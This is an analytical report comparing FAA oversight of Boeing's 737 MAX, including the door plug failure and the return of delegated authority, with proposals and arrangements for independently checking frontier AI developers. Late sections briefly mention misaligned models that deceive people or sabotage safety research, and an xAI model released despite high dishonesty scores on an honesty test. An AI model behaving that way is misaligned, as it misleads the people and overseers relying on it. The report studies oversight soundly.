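The compromise lets the 737-10 enter service without the full alerting system that Congress had originally required. But the retrofit covers every MAX already flying, and the original rule would have left those aircraft unchanged. The later law may therefore protect more passengers from the failure that led to both crashes. For other problems, such as several unrelated alarms at once, MAX crews will still have less help deciding what to handle first than the original rule would have required on the two new models.

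### What the law left alone

The Act still lets the FAA delegate most compliance findings to a company's unit, including findings about critical features once the FAA has checked the assumptions about pilots. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for another three years.

Congress also kept the arrangement that creates the conflict of interest. Under the U.S. Code, a new unit member must be an employee, contractor or consultant of the company, or work for one of its suppliers. The Act protects unit members from reprisals, but the company still pays them and controls their careers. The FAA can reject a candidate but cannot propose one.

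## 2024 to 2026: the door plug failure and the return of Boeing's authority

On 5 January 2024, three years after Congress passed the reform law, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The cabin lost pressure, and a flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries before the pilots landed safely. The aircraft had been in service for eight weeks. Unlike MCAS, which was part of the approved design, this was a production fault. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts that the design required.

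### How the bolts went missing

The panel, which Boeing calls a mid exit door plug, fills an opening of about 29 by 59 inches where an aircraft with more seats would need an emergency exit. Twelve fittings stop the plug from moving outwards, but only while it sits at the right height. Four bolts keep it from sliding up. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the plug crept upwards by fractions of an inch over about 150 flights until it came free.

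Boeing workers found five damaged rivets beside the plug on 1 September 2023, the day after the fuselage reached the company's factory in Renton, Washington. A contractor for Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the fuselage, recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's inspectors found the old ones under new paint. On 18 September someone opened the plug so that Spirit could reach the rivets, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which lists the steps and inspections needed to put parts back. Nobody created one, although a log entry from the day before included a note that a removal would have to be written up first.

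Someone closed the plug without its bolts on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the team that worked on doors was on duty. The next day an inspector signed off the rivet work after confirming that each recorded step had a signature. She did not look at the aircraft, and an interior panel already hid the plug. If Boeing had recorded the plug's removal, it would have had to inspect the plug after it was closed. None of the employees who gave evidence to the NTSB said they knew who had opened or closed it.

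Boeing and the FAA both knew that workers struggled with the procedure for removing parts. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years, and it had come up in 16 compliance cases since 2018, nine of them reported by Boeing. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrections, but the problems continued. In the year to September 2023, FAA audits at Renton led to 68 alleged breaches, none of which concerned the procedure. The agency had five inspectors assigned to 737 production.

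The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers as the probable cause of the door plug failure, and the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. Boeing had cut its workforce after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired many people with no manufacturing experience. An executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30 percent in a decade.

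The evidence for a production fault is strong. After the accident, airlines inspected 169 other aircraft of the same model and found all the bolts in place. Boeing also found removal records for 62 earlier occasions on which workers had opened or removed a plug, but its search could not have found jobs that nobody recorded.

A better design could still have made the mistake less dangerous. Boeing has since developed extra devices that would hold the plug in place without its bolts and prevent workers from fitting the interior panel unless the devices are engaged. In June 2025 the NTSB recommended them for new aircraft and those already in service.

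### What the expert panel found

The panel that Congress had ordered to review Boeing's ODA published its report in February 2024, seven weeks after the accident. The panel had worked for a year and did not investigate the door plug. The report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees.

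The panel had good access, but Boeing set some of the terms. Panel members signed confidentiality agreements that kept company information out of the report, and they sent all their requests through two Boeing contacts. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The report describes in some detail how retaliation could still happen, but it gives too few numbers to show whether fear of retaliation had fallen since Boeing's 2016 survey.

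| Boeing's arrangement | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Management of the ODA unit separate from design engineers and business units, since 2021 | Some engineers in the unit had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones |
| Annual audits of unit members' work for the FAA | The member's company supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, took part |
| Investigations of safety reports | A manager who decided pay and promotions could investigate a report from their own part of the company |
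| Speak Up, a confidential reporting system | Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers |
| Measures to protect unit members' independence | Boeing gave the panel no data on whether they worked |

The expert panel concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and temporary layoffs. Some unit members reported that their managers treated them differently, or changed their assignments, after they raised concerns about interference. These are individual accounts, but they describe pressure that would be hard to prove under a law aimed at "blatant or egregious" behaviour.

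The preference for telling managers may mean that employees trusted them. But Boeing did not consistently enter those reports in its safety management system, so a warning could fail to get past one manager. The concerns about MCAS in 2016 had also stayed among colleagues.

Separation also made some unit members and other engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and some people mistook heated technical arguments for interference. An engineer who avoids a unit member for this reason loses a chance to find a problem early. The panel recommended that Boeing clarify how unit members could advise colleagues without compromising their independence.

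FAA interviewees described cases where the agency's managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member who contacts the FAA directly, as the 2020 law allows, gains little if a manager there can settle the matter with Boeing. The panel recommended requiring FAA managers to consult the oversight team before making such agreements.

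The panel also found that Boeing had let its human factors expertise decline since it developed the 757 and 767, through reorganisations, staff cuts and the move of its headquarters. The company was rebuilding that expertise five years after the crashes exposed its wrong assumptions about pilots. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

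The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It asked Boeing to make its investigations of safety reports more independent, and asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing company supervisors from the audits of unit members. None of the recommendations would end Boeing's delegated authority or have someone other than Boeing pay the unit members.

The NTSB later found similar weaknesses on the factory floor. None of the 15 production workers and managers it asked could explain what a safety management system was, although the FAA had accepted Boeing's in 2020. The NTSB's report, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

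### The proposed fine and the limit on production

On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's Renton factory and at Spirit's in Wichita, Kansas. It also alleged that a unit member had determined that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that a Boeing employee had then pressed the member to sign it off so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

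The FAA did not say whether the unit member gave in or what the signature was for. According to the agency's dates, Boeing could not issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX at the time, so the signature probably concerned an earlier inspection. Unit members still carried out such inspections in the factory, where they faced the same conflict of interest.

Boeing had 30 days after receiving the FAA's letters to respond. It said it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to the safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The FAA's claims were still allegations at that stage, and the penalty was not final.

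Boeing had settled similar allegations before. The FAA had alleged that managers outside the ODA unit put undue pressure on unit members between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both MAX crashes. In a second case, it alleged pressure over an aircraft inspection in February 2020. The FAA proposed penalties of about $1.25 million for these and related violations, and Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million, according to the FAA.

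The FAA said the 2025 fines were the maximum the law allowed, but they came to about a quarter of what Boeing earned on a single MAX, using the low end of Moody's estimate, $12 million. A manager worried about a late delivery would have little reason to fear a fine of that size.

The limit on production probably mattered more to Boeing. After the door plug accident, the FAA stopped the company from increasing MAX production. The limit was 38 aircraft a month and still applied in September 2025, according to *FAA Proposes $3.1 Million Fine Against Boeing for Safety Violations* (2025). Boeing had been building 30 to 38 a month before the accident, so the limit mainly prevented growth. But the company wanted to return to its earlier rate of about 52. At $12 million an aircraft, the difference would be worth

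(52 − 38) × $12 million = $168 million a month

Boeing may not have been able to build that many because so many of its workers were inexperienced. But even one extra aircraft a month would have earned it more than the fine.

### Who issued the airworthiness certificates

The FAA took over the last check on new aircraft in stages and returned it in stages.

| Date | 737 MAX | 787 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FAA takes over after the two crashes | Boeing continues |
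| 2022 | FAA continues | FAA takes over because of production quality problems |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks, for some aircraft | The same |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing issues certificates for all new aircraft | The same |

Some press accounts date the withdrawal to 2024. *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal, described it as part of the response to the door plug accident. By the FAA's dates, the agency was already issuing the certificates for new MAX aircraft when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft in October 2023. If the agency followed that arrangement here, its own staff approved an aircraft with four missing bolts. They could hardly have seen the problem by then without removing the interior panel.

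Boeing kept its ODA throughout, including its authority to make findings about designs. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the ODA for three years from 1 June. The 2025 case alleged pressure during the previous term, which the FAA had kept short partly because of concerns about interference. The agency announced the alternating-week arrangement on 26 September 2025, two weeks after it proposed the fines.

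### The alternating weeks as an experiment

In July 2026 the FAA said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks Boeing handled and the weeks the agency handled itself. The FAA cited this result when it restored Boeing's authority in full.

Alternating weeks were a better test than returning the authority and watching what happened. Boeing and the FAA checked aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so a general improvement in production would have affected both sets of results. But in its announcement, the FAA did not give the number of aircraft or faults, or explain how close the results had to be to count as comparable.

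The FAA also did not make clear what it counted as a finding. If it meant faults discovered during the final check, similar numbers would be evidence that Boeing's staff were about as strict as the FAA's. If it meant the general quality of the aircraft, they would be much weaker evidence of that. The Alaska Airlines aircraft spent two months with Boeing between the arrival of its fuselage and delivery. An aircraft certified in one of Boeing's weeks could therefore have been mostly assembled in earlier weeks, including the FAA's.

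The FAA did not say whether the people making or recording the findings knew whose week it was to issue certificates. Those issuing the certificates must have known. Boeing's staff also knew that good results could restore the company's authority, which gave them a reason to be unusually careful during the eight-month trial. They might be less careful afterward.

The trial was also too small to say much about rare faults. Suppose that it covered every MAX and that Boeing built 38 a month. Eight months would then give 304 aircraft, or 152 for each side. Of the 170 aircraft of the Alaska Airlines model whose plugs investigators or airlines could check, one had missing bolts. At that rate, the chance that none of the 152 aircraft in Boeing's weeks had such a fault is

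(169 / 170)^152 ≈ 41 percent

So even if Boeing's staff would have missed every fault of this kind, there would be about a four in ten chance that no such faults occurred. The trial covered only some aircraft, so it was an even weaker test of whether staff would catch rare faults on the MAX.

The FAA could have learned more by having its inspectors and Boeing's check the same aircraft without seeing each other's results, and then counting the faults that only one side found. That would have meant more work for its inspectors, and the FAA (2025) wanted to free them to watch assembly earlier in the process. The door plug accident supports that aim, because an inspector who saw the open plug in September 2023 would have had a much better chance of noticing the missing bolts than one who saw the finished cabin in October. Whether restoring Boeing's authority makes aircraft safer therefore depends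 partly on whether FAA inspectors use the time they save to watch assembly.

None of this tests how well Boeing judges a design. In a final inspection, inspectors compare an aircraft with drawings and rules that the FAA has already approved, and another inspector can usually confirm the answer. Rating the danger of MCAS required predicting how pilots would behave. If Boeing and the FAA had alternated weeks of final inspections before the crashes, their findings could have been comparable on all 387 MAX aircraft delivered by March 2019 without either of them identifying the danger of MCAS.

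A closer test of design judgement would be to have unit members and FAA engineers separately rate the failures in the same safety documents. But agreement would not prove that they were right. In 2019 an FAA review accepted MCAS as compliant under the same guidance on pilots that Boeing had used.

### What the FAA did on the 737-7 and 737-10

The approvals of the last two MAX models are better evidence of how the FAA now handles design. The agency approved the 737-7 on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. Investigators had criticised its work in most of these areas on the first MAX.

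The phrase could mean that an FAA engineer made a compliance finding or only read one that a unit member had made, and the FAA did not say how often it did each. On the first MAX, key engineers missed the change to MCAS despite years of FAA review. The new statement is encouraging because it mentions the right areas, but it doesn't show how much of the work the FAA did itself.

The FAA's treatment of the engine anti-ice system is more specific evidence of change. Boeing had found that in rare conditions the system could overheat the engine inlet unless pilots intervened. The FAA had relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS failure, but this time it required a redesigned system, along with updates to the flight-control software and crew alerts, before it approved the 737-7.

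The FAA approved the 737-10 on 20 October 2026. Boeing once expected to deliver the first one in 2023 and now expects to do so in 2027, the Associated Press reported in OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Customers were waiting for 1,555 of them, more than 30 percent of all undelivered MAX orders. Boeing had a commercial interest in faster approval, so the long delay is some evidence that the FAA did not time its decision to suit the company's schedule.

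The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, cited thousands of hours of test flights in support of the approval. Boeing made 976 flights, according to its *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). Test flights are essential, but they are not the best evidence that Boeing and the FAA have avoided another mistake like MCAS. Boeing had also flown the first MAX extensively, and the mistake was in Boeing's safety assessment.

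On 28 July 2026, with the planned flights finished, Boeing reported that the system safety assessments for the 737-10 were 32 percent complete. The FAA approved the aircraft twelve weeks later. Boeing and the FAA therefore finished a large part of the most relevant safety work near the end of the project, as they had on the first MAX. This does not show that anyone rushed, since much of the analysis may have been ready and awaiting formal completion, and the 737-10 shares many systems with the 737-7.

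The 737-10 has better protection against the fault that started both accident sequences. Boeing (2026) listed the enhanced angle-of-attack system among the aircraft's safety improvements. The 737-10's approval triggered the retrofit deadlines for the rest of the fleet. New MAX aircraft must have the required additions from October 2027, and every MAX in operation must have them from October 2029.

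## 2019 to 2026: how the Boeing comparison entered AI policy, and who checks AI developers now

Researchers began to draw lessons from the 737 MAX for AI while the aircraft was still grounded. Since then, some writers on AI policy have cited the FAA's handling of Boeing as a warning against letting companies check their own products. Others, including the head of one of the largest AI companies, want an AI regulator modelled on the FAA. These positions can be compatible, but a proposal to copy the FAA has to specify who would do the checking.

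### Two early lessons: outside regulators and internal audits

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, proposed that governments create a market for regulation. A government would decide what result it wants and authorise private regulators to bring it about. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government would supervise the regulators.

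They concluded from the crashes that independent regulators should do the checking that the FAA had left to Boeing, and that the government needs enough money to supervise whoever does it. They supported the second point with findings by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. In fiscal year 2014, one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who worked on the agency's behalf, but reviewed the work of only nine. In an earlier case, FAA managers overruled staff who recommended removing an administrator of Boeing's ODA.

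Clark and Hadfield imagined manufacturers spinning out a separate safety company. The FAA would judge the company on whether new aircraft were safe and whether typical pilots could learn to fly them within a day. The company's staff would have had good reason to test MCAS with ordinary pilots, and no Boeing manager could have told them to hurry. But manufacturers would still have been its customers, and the paper's account of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis shows how private checkers can compete by lowering their standards. A one-day target would also have created pressure to keep training short, as did Boeing's promise to airlines that pilots would need very little.

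The paper has two small errors. It dates the switch to ODA to 2004, when the FAA had only proposed it, and it attributes the conflict of interest to "airline employees", although these employees worked for the manufacturer. Calling the system "self-regulation" is more misleading, because Boeing's unit members applied rules the FAA had written.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, argued for audits by a company's own employees. They pointed out that outside auditors can usually see only a model's outputs, while insiders can also examine its training data and earlier versions. They wanted a dedicated internal team that would check each AI product before launch and could recommend that the company abandon it.

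They concluded from the 737 MAX that "safety is never finished" and that business interests can compromise standards. They supported the first point by arguing mathematically that small risks add up, making disaster certain unless people keep reducing them. If each hour of flight carries the same small chance *p* of a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches 100 percent as *n* grows.

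This is true over an unlimited time, but it does not explain the MAX. By KNKT's rough estimate, the fleet had flown 500,000 hours when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. If an MCAS failure had met the usual limit for a catastrophic failure, the chance of seeing one by then would have been

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^500,000 ≈ 0.05 percent

The crash came so early because Boeing had misjudged the danger, and more vigilance over a correctly estimated small risk would not have helped.

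Raji and colleagues also recommended that AI companies borrow failure modes and effects analysis from aerospace. Boeing did not have to apply this method to MCAS because it had rated a failure of the system "major". An AI company's internal audit could have the same gap if the company decides which risks to examine thoroughly.

Boeing's experience also weakens the argument that insiders make better auditors because they can see more. At least four unit members knew about the "catastrophic" 2012 simulator result, and apparently none of them told the FAA. Raji and colleagues accepted part of this problem, writing that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit" and treating such audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

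### Approval before release, and independent auditors

A much more literal translation of aircraft certification into AI came in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for what it calls approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it. The regulator in the proposal is an imaginary Federal AI Administration, and the process takes most of its steps and terms from the FAA:

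1. Before training a very large model, the developer applies for permission. It states how much computing power it will use, what abilities it expects and how it will prevent theft.
2. During training, the developer and the agency agree on the requirements that the model must meet and the tests that will show it does.
3. The developer runs the tests and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement.
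4. The agency, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests, possibly without telling the developer in advance which ones. It can also run tests of its own.
5. If the model passes, the agency approves it for stated uses and continues to inspect the developer.

In this scheme, the developer shows that it has met the requirements, and the agency determines whether it has. *Certified Safe* cites the 737 MAX as a case of an applicant evading its regulator, in which Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement and covered up what it knew about unsafe systems. The waiver concerned the cockpit alerts, and the rules allowed it, but Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS.

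Deception was only part of the problem. Boeing did run simulator tests, but they left out the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. If the FAA had repeated those tests exactly, it would probably have got the same reassuring results. It would have needed a different test to catch the mistake, so a regulator's freedom to design its own tests may matter more than its right to repeat the developer's.

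The FAA grounded the 737-9 in January 2024, the day after the door plug accident, and stopped Boeing from increasing production. *Certified Safe* also misdates the grounding to March and wrongly describes a halt in production. It praises the FAA's process because US commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, but that figure leaves out both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines.

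The proposal describes writing a complete list of safety requirements as one of its hardest problems, because AI is new and researchers may not foresee every kind of harm. Another is that a company could get one model approved and then release a different one. The 737 MAX makes the first problem look worse, because aviation's guidance on pilots was still wrong after decades of experience.

By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had inferred from the 737 MAX crashes that auditors of AI companies "must be genuinely independent third parties", and that an overseer who cannot understand the technology risks becoming a "rubber stamp". They favoured private auditors under public oversight because governments struggle to match private salaries. They also repeated the 96 percent figure as a share of the aircraft's parts, which is probably a mistake.

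The evidence supports the paper's second lesson at least as well as the first, since the FAA's draft review accepted MCAS between the two crashes. Independent auditors also need good information, and the paper grades audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take the company's word. It treats the first level as the best current practice and the second, which gives auditors more access to confidential information, as a goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

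*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), a later paper, put more weight on how oversight decays. It argued that decades of mostly successful work together had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of verifying its work independently. This fits the MAX's certification, in which the FAA delegated more work to Boeing as its confidence in the company grew. The argument is harder to apply to AI developers in the United States, where no agency has had comparable powers over them. The more comparable risk may be that outside evaluators come to trust a company too readily after working with it for years.

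### The FAA as a model: the proposals of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed regulating AI much as the FAA regulates aviation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted compulsory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

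Amodei suggested that the testing could be done by either a government agency "similar to the FAA" or a group of private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He called the second option a "regulatory markets" approach. Clark, who had proposed such markets in 2020, later co-founded Anthropic. The comparison to the FAA is slightly inaccurate, because an agency that tested AI models itself would be doing more than the FAA usually does.

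A longer framework that the company published with the essay is closer to actual FAA practice. Under this framework (Anthropic, 2026), developers would continue to test their own models, but within six months of the law's enactment each would also have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, and could question the developer. It would then publish its own view of the risks, with few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information.

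Under this plan, the government could leave the checking to private organisations but not to the developer's own staff, because evaluators would not be allowed to have a financial interest in the developer. The same rule would have excluded the members of Boeing's unit. Developers would normally hire their evaluators, although Anthropic suggests that an agency could assign them at random in high-stakes cases.

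The blocking power differs more from the FAA's. Anthropic offers a range of options under which an agency would mostly step in after a violation, rather than require approval in advance. Violations would include a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding that a released model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

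One optional safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It could act only if the developer or the evaluator had first found the danger, or if there was some other violation. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions. But if Boeing and an outside evaluator had both accepted the "major" rating for MCAS, disagreement from the FAA's own engineers would not have been enough for an FAA bound by such a rule to block the aircraft.

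OpenAI had published a rival plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days earlier. Under this plan, models would be tested before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already evaluates some models by agreement with developers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, companies would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response.

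CAISI would also certify private organisations to examine developers periodically, including how they use powerful models internally. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check that it was following its own safety framework and the legal requirements. OpenAI would therefore let outside organisations do some of the checking, but it does not propose that a developer's employees act for the government.

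If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would spare developers the delays that aircraft manufacturers complained about, but if CAISI were as short of experienced staff as the FAA's Boeing office, developers could release models that it hadn't examined.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, called Anthropic's plan "a sharply different answer" on whether the government should be able to block a release. The two plans are closer on testing, since both have the developer run its own tests first. Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its lead. It also reported that the company's ideas went far beyond anything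 Washington was seriously considering. By December, members of Congress had proposed giving the government similar powers.

### Who checks frontier developers in December 2026

Developers still do most of the checking under their own frameworks. OpenAI's main policy is its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company published a second document explaining how its practices fit the new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

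California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that states had passed modest laws that mirror what the industry already does, while the most demanding bills had failed. Such laws are easier to comply with, but they have changed relatively little about who judges a model.

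EU law gives a public authority more power. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice report to the Commission's AI Office, largely in private.

Under the newest arrangements, outside assessors work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. The company compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not the same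 authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency with legal powers over the bank.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if an assessor is warning about a model OpenAI is about to release.

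METR now works inside two competing developers, so it may notice when one is less careful than the other. Its presence at both also suggests that few organisations can do this work, a shortage that Brundage and colleagues had noted. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to their paper.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what those auditors will check.

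| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | What the checker may see | Whether it may publish | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The developer, which mostly uses its own staff | Whatever the developer allows | The developer publishes its own report | Only the developer can |
| California law | The developer, if it wants an outside checker | Whatever the developer allows; the public sees summaries | The developer must publish, with some redactions | No |
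| EU law | The developer picks its own evaluators; the Commission can appoint experts | Private reports, and the model if the Commission evaluates it | Much of the material stays private | The Commission can ask for restrictions or withdrawal, backed by fines |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | No |
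| White House accord | The developer | Unclear in early December | Unclear in early December | No; the accord is voluntary |

The table shows more progress on access and publication than on the power to stop a release. A critical report could still alarm customers, investors or legislators, but they would have to act in time, and the developer could release the model anyway.

### The bills before Congress

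Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest proposal to a type certificate. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could presumably see much of what METR's staff can see at Anthropic, but the government would choose them and could act on what they found. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months.

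Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without them, a regulator would have more freedom to respond to new dangers than the FAA, which checks designs against written rules. But the regulator would have more trouble showing a court or the developer exactly what a blocked model had failed to do.

Under all three, evaluators would report to an agency that could act, so the right to publish matters less for stopping a dangerous release than it does for an embedded assessor. Publishing would still help others check the regulator. The FAA kept its estimate of 15 more MAX crashes to itself, so others could not question its decision to let the aircraft keep flying.

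### A borrowed power and a company's own discretion

A Boeing unit member depended on Boeing for pay and promotion but had the legal power to hold up a certificate by refusing to make a finding. A METR employee working inside Anthropic is in almost the opposite position, because they work for another organisation and can criticise Anthropic in public but have no comparable legal power.

Boeing's employees used authority that the FAA had delegated to them and could take back, as it did in 2019 with the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. In the United States, most AI developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, and no agency delegated that power to them or can withdraw it. A developer that ends its agreement with an outside assessor may lose public trust, but it can still release its next model.

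## Which causes of the Boeing failure also appear in AI testing

AI has had no disaster comparable to the MAX crashes, so the comparison has to be with how developers judge danger beforehand. Six of the mistakes that led Boeing and the FAA to underestimate the danger of MCAS have possible counterparts at AI companies. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic because it has let outsiders review its risk reports. This does not mean it is more careless than its competitors.

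| Cause at Boeing | Does it also appear in AI testing? |
|---|---|
| The company that would pay for a high danger rating set the rating | Yes |
| Nobody properly tested an assumption about how people would respond | Unproven |
| The product changed after its assessment | Partly |
| Each reviewer saw only part of the picture | Partly |
| Concerns stopped inside the company | Unproven |
| The release date limited the time for testing | Partly; the evidence mainly concerns outside testers |

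### The company that pays for a high danger rating sets it

Boeing rated an MCAS failure as only "major", which spared the company further analysis and possibly a second sensor. An AI developer has a similar incentive to give its own model a low risk rating, because it may have to add expensive safeguards or delay the release if it rates the model as dangerous.

Anthropic's safety policy originally committed the company to pause development if a model crossed a capability threshold and it could not put the required safeguards in place. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said this commitment created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements. Gallagher writes from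 the perspective of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, but the admission is credible because it came from someone explaining Anthropic's decisions.

Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A developer that no longer has to pause has less reason to underrate the danger of its models, but a high danger rating also does less to protect the public.

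The same month, a dispute over an OpenAI model showed how much can depend on a developer's reading of its own rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore also required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and might, for example, deceive people or sabotage safety research. The group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If the group is right on both points, OpenAI may have broken California's frontier AI law by not following its own framework.

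OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the documents ambiguous.

The dispute then depended on whether the model had that autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure it. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure something related, and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The California attorney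 general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* reports no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but OpenAI treated the model as if it had. That caution is hard to explain if commercial pressure decides every rating. OpenAI also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it treated the ability as absent and so avoided the extra safeguards.

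Boeing did something similar when it rated MCAS "hazardous" in harder manoeuvres but took a credit that meant the rating had no practical effect. The OpenAI case is milder, because the High rating activated cybersecurity safeguards and OpenAI's internal experts may have been right about autonomy. But no independent body could settle that question before the release.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, set itself a numerical limit in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Boeing could argue with the FAA about an exception to a rule, but xAI could grant one to itself.

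Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected the company to update the public version of the report.

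METR still agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of that evidence appeared only after Anthropic released the model.

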